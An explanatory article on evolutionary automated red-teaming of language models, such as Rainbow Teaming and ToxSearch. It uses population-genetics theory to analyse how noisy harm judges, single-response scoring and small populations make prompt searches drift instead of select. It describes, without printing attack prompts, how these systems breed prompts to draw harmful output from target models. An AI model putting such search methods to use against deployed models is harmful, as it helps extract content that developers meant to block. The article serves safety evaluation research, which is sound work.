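# When noisy judges make automated red-teaming search drift instead of select

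## How evolutionary red-teaming works

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it produce output that its developers meant to prevent, such as help with a crime, so that they can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. Human testers do this well but slowly, so researchers have automated much of the work, usually by having one language model write test prompts for another. Evolutionary red-teaming is a family of these automated methods based on evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods that imitate breeding. They keep a population of candidate solutions, measure how good each one is, make altered copies of the better ones, and repeat. In red-teaming, the candidates are prompts, and a prompt is good if it draws a harmful response.

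The target is the language model under test, and the judge is the program or model that scores whether the target's response counts as a successful attack. Most of these methods only need to send prompts to the target and read its responses, so they also work on commercial models that are accessible only through an interface. But without access to the target's inner workings, the search depends heavily on the judge. If the judge's scores are poor, the search has little else to distinguish promising prompts from useless ones.

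### One generation, step by step

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, November 2026) describes a typical system. The study tests whether it helps to divide the population into "species" of similar prompts and breed within them. Every run starts with the same 50 prompts, sampled once from four public collections of harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, both writes the new prompts and answers them as the target. Each run ends after 2,000 distinct prompts, and the study includes ten runs for each of five configurations.

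The algorithm starts each generation by choosing parent prompts. By default, it draws two from one randomly chosen species. If the population's average score has stopped rising over the last five generations, it instead takes the best prompt from the best species and two others from the same species. If the average is still rising but the best score has not risen for five generations, it takes one prompt from each of three random species to widen the search.

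In the next step, variation, the algorithm instructs the prompt-writing model to alter one parent or combine several, and the model returns a new prompt. The algorithm sends this offspring to the target and collects the response.

Then the judge scores the response. Shelar and Desell use an OpenAI moderation model, which rates text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. They take the rating for illicit content as the score. If a response is short and matches one of 78 stock patterns, they count it as a refusal and multiply its score by 0.85.

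Last, the algorithm decides which prompts remain available as parents, and the two grouping methods under comparison do this differently. Leader-follower grouping builds each species around its best-scoring member, keeps at most 25 members, and moves the rest to an archive that supplies no parents. Incremental DBSCAN, a clustering method, links prompts through chains of near neighbours and archives none of them. Under both methods, a species that goes seven generations without improving stops supplying parents.

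Other systems arrange the steps differently. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, keeps the population at a fixed size and replaces the whole previous generation with its offspring. *REPRO* (2026) divides each generation into five phases and feeds information about earlier attempts into the mutation step. All of them keep a recognisable cycle of parents, variation, query, score and survival.

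Shelar and Desell measured each run by the average score of its 50 best prompts. The median over ten runs was 0.80 when incremental DBSCAN formed the species, with either of two measures of similarity. Leader-follower grouping reached 0.69 with one measure and 0.63 with the other, and a baseline without species reached 0.60. To compute bootstrap intervals for the difference between DBSCAN and leader-follower grouping, Shelar and Desell resampled the ten runs 10,000 times, recalculated the difference each time, and kept the middle 95% of the results. The estimated difference was 0.050 with the first measure (interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with the second (−0.004 to 0.315). Because both intervals include zero, they decline to rank the methods.

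Those intervals are wide even though all ten runs of a configuration had the same starting prompts, models, budget and judge (barring a silent update by OpenAI, which the paper notes is possible). The spread between runs must therefore come almost entirely from chance events inside the loop. This makes final scores from a handful of runs weak evidence of what drove the population to where it ended up. The scores may have failed to guide the search, but a run that happens to find a good prompt early and then exploits it will also end far from the others.

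### Ranked populations and archives

Most systems organise their prompts in one of two ways. The simpler is a single ranked population, in which every prompt competes with every other. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell), the predecessor of the system above, starts from 100 questions and runs for 50 generations, with Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, as judge. It labels a prompt elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far, and deletes any prompt that scores 3% of the best or less. It usually picks one random elite and one random non-elite as parents. The score therefore affects both which prompts breed and which survive, but prompts within a tier are equally likely to be picked as parents. An earlier version with a fixed population size quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses, so *ToxSearch* lets the population grow.

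The other design is an archive. It goes back to MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune developed on problems such as robot design (*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, 2015). The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with those features, such as the fastest robot of that height and weight. The algorithm repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, alters a copy of its occupant, and works out which cell the offspring belongs to. The offspring takes that cell if the cell is empty or its occupant performs worse. Solutions compete only within a cell, so a strong solution in one cell cannot displace a weaker one elsewhere.

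*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied this design to language-model red-teaming. Its grid crosses ten risk categories with ten attack styles, making 100 cells that hold one prompt each. Each iteration draws a parent prompt uniformly at random and picks a cell to improve, favoring cells whose prompts score low. A language model rewrites the parent to fit that cell, and a filter discards the result if it is too similar to the parent. The judge, another language model, then compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt and picks the more harmful one. To reduce error, the method takes a majority vote over several comparisons and swaps the order of the two responses.

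This scheme chooses parent prompts regardless of score, so the judge influences the population only by deciding which prompts get replaced. If its comparisons were random, prompts would come and go at random, and the grid would still look full and varied. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the value of inheritance with a version that wrote every prompt from scratch instead of building on the archive, and it found fewer successful attacks. Isolating the effect of the judge's choices would require another run that replaced them with random ones.

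They also tried replacing the pairwise judge with a numerical score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The scores soon reached the maximum of 1.0, after which hardly any offspring could beat an occupant and updates to the archive became rare. The pairwise version kept updating, but those updates weren't necessarily improvements, since a judge that has to choose between two equally harmful responses will still pick one.

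All these systems are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. After 2,000 iterations, the archives of Samvelyan and colleagues reached an ASR of about 92% against two Llama models and 98% against two less guarded models, with GPT-4 as the scoring model. The rate depends on how success is defined. In some experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues drew four responses per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any response was harmful. A prompt that works one time in five would pass that test 59% of the time. The ASR also depends on the judge. We want to know the true success probability, p, which is the chance that a given prompt draws a response that careful human labelling would call harmful.

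The archive design spread quickly. Meta used it to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3, according to Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024). Ruby Teaming, another 2024 system, added a memory of successful attacks as a third dimension of the grid. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts and replaces pairwise comparison with an absolute score, admitting every prompt that scores above 0.6. Its archives grew to about 10,000 prompts against one target, while the original design holds at most 100. Because it draws parents uniformly, a prompt that barely clears the threshold is as likely to be chosen as a parent as one with a perfect score, so selection among the admitted prompts is very weak.

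*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the archive differently, as a source of examples for training several specialised attacker models. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the design to agents, models that act through tools such as email or a file system. It has an 8×8 grid and a judge that sorts each attempt into one of four levels, from outright refusal to a fully completed harmful action. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, it favours cells with high success when choosing parents, so the judge's errors can affect the choice of parents as well as replacement. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses a small run, with a population of 30 over 30 generations, because of the cost of querying commercial models.

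### Where chance enters

Chance enters the loop at four points, the first of which is mutation. Language models choose words by weighted random sampling, and the temperature setting controls how often they choose less likely words. Shelar and Desell run their prompt writer at a temperature of 0.9, so the same parent and instruction yield different offspring each time. Most of these offspring are no improvement. In *ToxSearch*, children scored below their parents on average for all twelve mutation and combination operators, by 0.06 to 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. (Part of that drop may not be real, since parents are selected for a single high score, which may have been lucky.) The changes varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.1, so some children did better than their parents, and the search makes progress only if it selects those children.

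The target also samples its words, at a temperature of 0.8 in the November 2026 experiments. The same prompt may draw a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next, so p is a probability rather than a yes or no. Yet both of Shelar and Desell's systems score each prompt on only one response. *ToxSearch* explicitly states that each prompt is evaluated once, without resampling.

One response from each of two prompts is often too little to show which prompt is better, even when the judge makes no mistakes. As an illustration not taken from the literature, suppose one prompt elicits a harmful response with probability p = 0.3 and another with p = 0.2, and a flawless judge marks one response from each as harmful or harmless. The better prompt is 50% more likely to succeed, but it wins outright only when it succeeds and the other fails, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The worse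 prompt wins outright with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the remaining 62% of cases the two tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides.

Real judges make mistakes, and some give different verdicts on the same text. Dang and colleagues, for example, run theirs at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated votes, as in Rainbow Teaming, average out this variation but don't correct an error the judge makes every time. The choice of parents is also random by design in every system described here whose selection rule is known, even where the rule favours high scores. A good prompt may never come up before the budget runs out, and a mediocre one may come up repeatedly.

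### Drift, and its other meaning

When chance determines which prompts reproduce, the population still changes. If a population of constant size starts with 50 equally good prompts, some will by luck leave several offspring and others none. Lines that die out never return, so after enough generations every surviving prompt descends from the same one of the original 50, even though that ancestor was no better than the rest. Biologists call this kind of chance change genetic drift. Drift can look like success, because the population converges on one theme just as it would if that theme worked best.

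The theory of evolutionary algorithms also uses the word "drift", but with nearly the opposite meaning. In "drift analysis", drift is an algorithm's expected progress towards its goal in one step, and theorists use it to bound how long a search will take. From here on, "drift" on its own always means genetic drift.

The natural place to look for drift is the lineage record, which logs each prompt's parent, score and generation. Shelar and Desell used parent links and text similarity to trace high-scoring prompts back to the 50 they started from. In one configuration, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts in the top score band descended from a single starting prompt. In another, 21 high-scoring species covered 20 different topics. The final count of 34 relatives is consistent with an ancestor that really was better at drawing harmful answers, an early run of luck that breeding multiplied, or a quirk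 of the moderation model that rewards one kind of text.

Population genetics distinguishes selection from random drift mainly by using the selection coefficient (the relative reproductive advantage of one variant over another per generation) and the effective population size (the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one). Applied to red-teaming, these quantities make it possible to calculate when a noisy judge's scores steer the search and when chance does.

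## When chance outweighs selection in a finite population

Population genetics describes how the make-up of a population changes when its members leave different numbers of offspring. Its basic results assume little about what is reproducing, so they apply to more than genes. For example, *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) applies them to traits that people learn from one another. A prompt that a language model rewrites from an earlier prompt is a similar case.

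### The Wright–Fisher model

The field's standard model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, is a population of fixed size N in which each generation completely replaces the last. Each member of the new generation is a copy of one parent drawn at random from the whole old generation, so the same parent can be copied several times. This is the haploid version of the model, in which each member carries one copy of each gene.

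Each parent leaves one offspring on average, but the number varies. In a population of 30, each random draw misses a given parent with probability 29/30, and all 30 draws miss it with probability (29/30)^30, or 36%. On average, more than a third of the population therefore leaves no offspring, even though every member had the same chance.

A variant is a feature that some members of the population carry and their offspring inherit, such as a prompt's topic or style of question. Its share of the population fluctuates until it reaches 0%, where the variant is lost, or 100%, which geneticists call fixation. Without new mutations, both outcomes are permanent. If the variant is neutral, meaning it has no effect on reproduction, its expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, so its probability of eventual fixation equals its current share. A neutral variant present in one prompt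 out of 30 has a 1/30 chance of fixation, or 3.3%.

Under selection, a carrier of a variant with selection coefficient s is 1 + s times as likely as a non-carrier to be drawn as the parent. With s = 0.1, carriers leave about 10% more offspring than non-carriers. In red-teaming, any such advantage has to come through the judge. In the simplest case, s = JΔp, where J measures how informative the judge is and Δp is the gap in true success probability.

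When a variant has share x, selection raises that share by about s·x(1 − x) per generation, while random draws change it with a standard deviation of √(x(1 − x)/N). In a population of 30 where half carry a variant with s = 0.01, selection adds 0.25 percentage points in one generation, while the standard deviation from chance is 9 points. Selection's small effects add up because they are always in the same direction, but selection works only while both types are present, and drift keeps eliminating one or the other.

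### Kimura's formula

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how this contest ends. The derivation by Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, starts from u(x), the probability that a variant with share x eventually reaches fixation. One generation changes x, but the average of u over all possible new shares must equal the old u, which already took those possibilities into account. If the changes are small, this condition becomes a differential equation:

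½V·u″ + M·u′ = 0

Here M = s·x(1 − x) is the mean change per generation and V = x(1 − x)/N is its variance. The factor x(1 − x) cancels, leaving u″ = −2Ns·u′. A variant with share 0 can never fix and one with share 1 already has, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The solution is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A new variant starts as a single copy, so x = 1/N and its chance of fixation is

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

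Kimura worked the example for organisms with two copies of each gene, which puts 4Ns in place of 2Ns, but noted that the general solution also holds for haploids. For a population of 30, the formula gives these values:

| Selection coefficient s | N·s | Chance of fixation | Relative to a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −1.5 | 0.55% | 0.17 |
| −0.01 | −0.3 | 2.5% | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.3% | 1 |
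| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 10% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 33% | 9.9 |

A 1% advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over only from the neutral 3.3% to 4.4%, and a variant with a 1% disadvantage still has a 2.5% chance. A 20% advantage raises the chance to about 33%, ten times the neutral value, but about two out of three such variants still disappear.

Most of those losses happen early, when a variant has only a few carriers and one unlucky generation can remove them all. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new variant with a small advantage has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, even in a very large population. The formula slightly overestimates survival at the bottom of the table because it assumes small changes per generation. For s = 0.2 in a large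 population, it gives 33%, while calculating the survival of a single line directly gives 31%.

### How large an advantage has to be

Few real populations reproduce exactly as the Wright–Fisher model does. Geneticists deal with this by using the effective population size, Ne, in place of the head count when they calculate the strength of drift. Joshi and colleagues give the fixation formula in this form:

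u = (1 − e^(−2Ne·s/N)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s))

The starting share is still one member out of N, but the relative strength of selection and drift depends on Ne. Dividing u by 1/N, the chance that a neutral change takes over, shows how much selection helps. For small s, this ratio is close to 2Ne·s / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s)), which depends only on the product Ne·s. An improvement is 1.1 times as likely to take over as a neutral change when Ne·s = 0.1, 2.3 times as likely when it is 1, and 10 times as likely when it is 5.

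By the same formula, the odds that selection favours an improvement over an equally large deterioration are about e^(2Ne·s) to one. That is 1.2 to one at Ne·s = 0.1, 7.4 to one at Ne·s = 1, and 22,000 to one at Ne·s = 5, so selection prevails only when Ne·s is well above 1. Joshi and colleagues put the boundary at about s = 1/(2Ne), but the change is gradual, and a variant at that point has only 1.6 times the chance of a neutral one. In a population of 30 with Ne = N, an advantage of 3% gives Ne·s of about 1, so reliable selection requires an advantage of perhaps 10% or more.

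A larger population makes a given improvement less likely to take over, but it reduces a neutral variant's chance much more. With s = 0.01, raising N from 30 to 300 lowers the improvement's chance of fixation from 4.4% to 2.0%, although the larger population also produces ten times as many new variants per generation. The neutral chance falls from 3.3% to 0.33%, so the improvement becomes six times as likely to take over as a neutral variant. Variants that take over the larger population are thus much more likely to have done so on merit.

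### Nearly neutral variants and the drift barrier

The geneticist Tomoko Ohta built a theory of evolution around this dependence on population size. Kimura had argued in 1968 that most genetic changes that spread through a species are neutral and spread by chance. In a 1973 paper in *Nature*, Ohta extended the theory to slightly harmful mutations (Sridhar 2020, introduction to an interview with Ohta, *Revisiting Ohta 1973*). Under this "nearly neutral" theory, a slightly harmful mutation spreads or disappears almost as if it had no effect in a species where Ne·s is far below 1 in magnitude, but selection removes the same mutation in a species with a much larger Ne.

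The theory implies a limit to improvement, which the biologist Michael Lynch calls the drift barrier. As a trait gets better, the remaining improvements tend to get smaller. Once their selection coefficients fall below about 1/Ne, selection can no longer reliably favour them, and the trait stops improving before it reaches the best possible value.

The main evidence comes from mutation rates. Most mutations are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA, but each further gain in accuracy is worth less. If drift sets the limit on accuracy, species with a small Ne should have higher mutation rates. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (2018) reports that the rate scales roughly inversely with Ne over a thousandfold range of Ne. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* (2026) reports that rates differ by two to three orders of magnitude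 between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but that it is less clear whether the theory explains differences among mammals or even among vertebrates. Species with very different Ne also differ in many other ways, so the broad correlation supports the theory but does not prove that drift causes the differences in mutation rate.

The effect is easier to isolate in mathematical models. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (2025) concludes that differences in effective population size (Ne) alone can give populations different average traits under identical selection and mutation. By the same logic, two red-teaming runs with the same judge, target and mutation operator could level off at different success rates because one had a larger population. A run may therefore plateau because its search is limited, even when better prompts are still within reach.

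The barrier can also be higher than 1/Ne. The calculations so far assume that chance affects each member independently and that s stays constant. Kimura showed that a favourable variant is less likely to take over if its advantage fluctuates randomly between generations. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* (2024) likewise finds that random fluctuations that affect a whole variant at once can raise the barrier well above its classical level. A judge whose leniency towards one style of prompt varied from generation to generation would have a similar effect.

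### Why convergence proves nothing

Drift alone makes a population converge, so convergence does not prove selection. Tracing ancestry back to a single common ancestor shows how long this takes. In a population of N, any two members have the same parent with probability 1/N. When the present population traces back to k ancestors, those ancestors form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the average wait until two of their lines merge is about 2N/(k(k − 1)) generations. Adding up these waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives 2(N − 1) generations, which is 58 for a population of 30 and 98 for a population of 50.

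The last merger alone takes about half of the time one family needs to take over, so the population is down to a few families long before then. After 30 generations of random breeding in a population of 30, the same size and length as Mitra's red-teaming run, only two or three of the original members would have living descendants on average.

The speed of convergence is also weak evidence of selection. By a calculation from the same theory, a new variant with s = 0.2 that takes over a population of 30 needs about 30 generations on average, about half the neutral time. But neutral times vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 32 generations, and roughly 15% of populations without selection would converge within 30 generations.

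Researchers on genetic algorithms (evolutionary algorithms that breed strings of symbols) call this problem "selection noise". In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) describe it as a cause of premature convergence, in which a population becomes uniform before it has found a good solution. They warn of this especially under weak selection, where the scores barely affect how the algorithm runs. To measure selection noise, they give every candidate the same score, switch off mutation and recombination, and count the generations until all candidates are identical. This count, the noise takeover time, depends on the selection rule as well as the population size, because some rules distribute offspring much less evenly than others.

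### How a selection rule lowers Ne

When Wright introduced effective population size in 1931, he already saw unequal families as a reason why it could be far below the head count. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) quotes his remark that numbers of surviving offspring "may vary tremendously either through selection or merely accidental causes". For a haploid population of constant size, Deffner and colleagues give the relation as

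Ne = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per member. Under Wright–Fisher sampling σ² is 1 − 1/N, which makes Ne equal to N. If every member left exactly one offspring, the variance would be zero and there would be no drift.

Rogers and Prügel-Bennett, in *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes* (1999), reached an equivalent result for algorithms. They calculated how quickly chance alone removes the variation in a population's scores, and found that the rate depends only on the population size and this same variance. Replacing the whole population at once gives Ne = N. In a "steady-state" algorithm, which copies one random member over another at each step, drift is twice as fast per N births, so Ne is about N/2. Duplicating every member and keeping a random half of the doubled population makes drift half as fast, so Ne is about 2N. Simulations with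 populations of 100, averaged over 10,000 runs, matched these predictions.

They also showed that drift can reduce performance. On a simple test problem with a population of 50 and weak selection, the steady-state algorithm at first improved as fast as the others, but it lost its variation sooner and its average score levelled off at a lower value.

Those figures describe random selection. Many evolutionary algorithms instead use tournaments, drawing t members at random and making the one with the best score a parent. If all scores are distinct, a member's rank determines its expected number of offspring. *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015), which evolves controllers for fluid flow this way, gives this number as about t(1 − x)^(t−1), where x is the member's rank as a fraction of the population, with the best at 0. In tournaments of two, the expected number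 is two for the best member, one for the middle member, and zero for the worst.

From this we can derive Ne (the derivation is not taken from the literature):

1. The average of the squared expected number, over all ranks, is t²/(2t − 1). The average number is 1, so the variance due to rank is t²/(2t − 1) − 1, which is 1/3 for tournaments of two and 4/5 for tournaments of three.
2. The random draws add a variance of about 1, as in the Wright–Fisher model. The total is therefore t²/(2t − 1), or 4/3 and 9/5.
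3. Dividing N by the total gives Ne of about 0.75N for tournaments of two and 0.56N for tournaments of three.

A formula from biology gives the same values. *Not Quite Lost in Translation*, a 2023 study of errors in protein production, accounts for variation in fitness that offspring do not inherit by reducing Ne to N/(1 + e²), where e² is the variance in fitness divided by the square of mean fitness. Setting e² to 1/3 and 4/5 gives 0.75N and 0.56N.

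For a population of 30, Ne is then about 22 with tournaments of two and 17 with tournaments of three, so the advantage at which Ne·s reaches 1 rises from 3.3% to 4.4% and 6%, respectively. Larger tournaments also increase the advantage of a prompt that really is better, so a low Ne alone doesn't show that they are worse.

These values assume that high ranks go to different prompts by luck each generation. If offspring inherit their parents' ranks, the same families win repeatedly and Ne over several generations is lower still. If all scores are tied and the algorithm breaks ties at random, a tournament is a random draw and Ne goes back up to N. A judge that gives distinct but meaningless scores thus causes faster drift than one that gives every prompt the same score.

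Restricting which prompts can be parents has a stronger effect. If an algorithm draws all parents at random from the top 10 of 30 prompts, Ne is 10. Temporary reductions also matter, because over several generations Ne is close to the harmonic mean of the population sizes, which depends heavily on the smallest. Deffner and colleagues give the example of a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 members ten generations ago and then recovered, leaving an effective size of about 92. A red-teaming run that restarts from its few best prompts would lower its Ne in a similar way, even if it quickly refilled the population.

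The sampling method can also reduce drift. Gulayeva and colleagues describe stochastic universal sampling, which keeps each member's number of offspring within one of its expected number. When all scores are equal, every member gets exactly one offspring, so the choice of parents no longer causes drift.

### Where the analogy strains

Kimura's formula assumes that offspring normally inherit a variant intact. In red-teaming, a language model rewrites the whole prompt each time, and the changes can be large. Suppose a feature gives a prompt 20% more offspring than its rivals but survives rewriting only 80% of the time. Each carrier then leaves about 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 offspring that still have the feature, so the feature tends to die out despite its advantage. A language model also produces some kinds of text more often than others, so rewriting can shift a population even when parents are chosen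 at random.

Fixation is harder to define for prompts. Every prompt may be worded differently, so fixation has to mean that a shared ancestor or an inherited feature has taken over the population. Prompts that combine several parents also have more than one line of ancestry. Biologists face a milder version of this problem in simulations with high mutation rates. *From Bad to Good*, a 2006 study of simulated evolution, counted a mutation as fixed once 95% of the population carried it, because constant new mutation made a stricter rule impractical. The study used Kimura's formula only as a rough approximation, since its populations differed significantly from the ideal population the formula assumes.

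Population size also often changes during a run. *ToxSearch* lets its population grow, which gradually weakens drift. In an archive such as Rainbow Teaming's, prompts compete only with others in the same cell. A single effective population size (Ne) for the whole system can then be misleading, because the other 99 cells don't enlarge the population of a cell that holds one prompt at a time.

Short runs are a more serious limitation. Kimura's formula gives the eventual outcome, but a run of 30 generations may stop long before any variant is fixed. In the earlier example, half of a population of 30 starts with an advantage of s = 0.01. By a calculation not taken from the literature, 30 generations of selection raise the expected share of the better half from 50% to about 55%. Chance makes that share vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, so in many runs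 the worse variant would end up in the majority or be the only one left.

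## How judge errors weaken selection

The formula s = JΔp follows from the judge's two error rates and the rules of a simple tournament.

### From error rates to a selection coefficient

Suppose the judge gives each response a yes/no verdict. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful. Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for a judge that flags harmless responses at a higher rate than harmful ones.

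A prompt with true success probability p draws a harmful response with probability p and a harmless one with probability 1 − p. The judge therefore flags its response with probability

p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR = FPR + J·p

This relation is standard in epidemiology and explains why a raw ASR can mislead. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. For a system that never succeeds, the formula gives a reported success rate of 30% with this judge.

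Comparing two prompts is more robust because both flag rates include the same FPR, which cancels in the subtraction. A true difference of Δp therefore appears as J·Δp.

Now let the algorithm choose a parent by a tournament of two, with one scored response per prompt. A flagged prompt beats an unflagged one, and a coin toss decides ties. Call the flag rates a for the better prompt and b for the worse one. The better prompt wins outright with probability a(1 − b) and wins half of the ties, so its total chance of winning is

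a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b) = ½ + ½JΔp

Filling a new generation of N prompts takes N tournaments with two places each, so each prompt enters two tournaments on average. A rare better prompt nearly always meets a worse one and wins with the probability above, which gives it 1 + JΔp offspring on average. The other prompts average almost exactly one each, so s = JΔp.

The result also holds when the better type is common. If its share is x, its members average 1 + (1 − x)JΔp offspring and the others average 1 − xJΔp. The difference is always JΔp, and the share rises by exactly JΔp·x(1 − x) per generation. This is the term M in Kimura's equation, with s = JΔp. (The tournament calculation and the numerical examples below are not taken from the literature unless a source is named.)

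### A worked comparison

Take a judge with TPR 0.85 and FPR 0.15, so J = 0.70, and two prompts with p = 0.10 and p = 0.20.

| | Perfect judge | Judge with J = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate of the worse prompt | 10% | 22% |
| Flag rate of the better prompt | 20% | 29% |
| Better prompt wins outright | 18% | 22.6% |
| Worse prompt wins outright | 8% | 15.6% |
| Tie | 74% | 61.8% |
| Better prompt wins after tie-breaking | 55% | 53.5% |
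| Selection coefficient s | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The imperfect judge produces fewer ties, but many of the extra decisions come from false positives, which favor the worse prompt more often than the better one. Fewer ties in a run's log can therefore be mistaken for an advantage.

An algorithm with access to each prompt's p would pick the better prompt every time. Scoring one response from each prompt lowers that rate to 55% even with a perfect judge, and judge errors lower it by another 1.5 percentage points. Most of the noise therefore comes from scoring only one response per prompt, but judge errors still matter because they reduce an already small selection coefficient by 30%.

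### When the judge treats the prompts differently

So far, we have assumed that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both prompts. Epidemiologists call this assumption non-differential misclassification. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) describes the version for drug trials, where a questionnaire must be equally accurate for patients on the drug and on the placebo.

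This assumption can easily fail. If the worse prompt tends to draw harmless responses that look alarming, the judge's FPR might be 0.25 for that prompt and 0.15 for the other. The worse prompt's flag rate is then 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 31%, which is above the better prompt's 29%. The better prompt wins only 49% of tournaments, and its selection coefficient is −0.02.

Error rates vary this much in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one judge's J on biology questions as 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Fiedler also corrected two models' scores using error rates measured on only one of them, and in one case the corrected comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

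The usual correction inverts the flag-rate formula, estimating p as (flag rate − FPR)/J. It can correct a reported ASR, but it can't strengthen selection when the error rates are the same for every prompt, because subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. If the rates differ between groups of prompts, correcting each group with its own rates can change the ranking, but this requires human-labelled responses from each group. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* describes this version for comparisons between groups of patients.

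### Scoring more than one response

The obvious remedy is to draw k fresh responses from each prompt and count the flags. The true gap between the average scores stays at JΔp, while the standard deviation of each average falls by a factor of √k. For large k, the better prompt wins with a probability of about

Φ(√k·JΔp / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the two prompts above:

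| Responses per prompt | Perfect judge | Judge with J = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 81% | 69% |
| 100 | 98% | 87% |

Scoring two responses per prompt with the imperfect judge is slightly more reliable than scoring one with a perfect judge. But the judge's errors matter more when the search must be more reliable still. To pick the better prompt 84% of the time, an algorithm needs about 25 responses per prompt with the perfect judge and about 77 with the imperfect one.

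A rare variant that wins a share W of its tournaments leaves 2W offspring on average, so its selection coefficient s is 2W − 1. By this formula, using five responses per prompt raises s from 0.07 to 0.19 with the imperfect judge. This calculation doesn't show whether the extra queries would do more good in a larger population.

Liu, Fairbank and colleagues (2016) found the same square-root pattern in a simpler setting in *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem*. They studied an algorithm that holds one string of bits, changes one bit at a time, and accepts the new string if it scores at least as well. The true score is the number of ones, and each measurement adds normally distributed noise. When the true difference equals one standard deviation of the noise, their formula gives a 76% chance of accepting an improvement after one measurement of each string and 92% after four. In the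 prompt example, the gap of 0.07 is about a sixth of the standard deviation of a single verdict, so reaching similar reliability takes far more responses.

The responses have to be fresh, because judging the same response again doesn't show how the target would answer next time. Fresh responses don't remove errors that the judge repeats for every response to a certain kind of prompt. As the number of responses, k, grows, a prompt's score approaches the rate at which the judge flags responses to it, and the prompt with the higher flag rate may still be worse at eliciting harmful responses.

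### Graded scores and the breeder's equation

Many judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict progress, is better suited to this case:

R = h²·S

S is the selection differential, the average score of the chosen parents minus that of the whole population. R is the response to selection, the change in the population's average score from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in scores that offspring inherit from their parents. If a prompt scored well because, by chance, the target complied once or the judge made a mistake, its offspring don't inherit that part of the score.

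Suppose the prompts' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and offspring inherit them fully. Variation between responses and judge errors together add noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. The heritability is then 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2. If scores are bell-shaped, tournaments of two choose parents whose observed scores average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.126 points. The offspring gain only 0.2 × 0.126 = 0.025 points. Without the noise, they would gain 0.056.

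This assumes that rewriting a prompt leaves its quality unchanged on average, which the lower scores of children in *ToxSearch* make doubtful. If rewriting lowers quality by 0.03 points on average, prompts in this example would still improve with noiseless scores but get worse with noisy ones. Averaging scores over five responses per prompt would raise heritability to 0.56 and the gain from selection to 0.042, which is more than the 0.03 lost to rewriting, so prompts would improve again.

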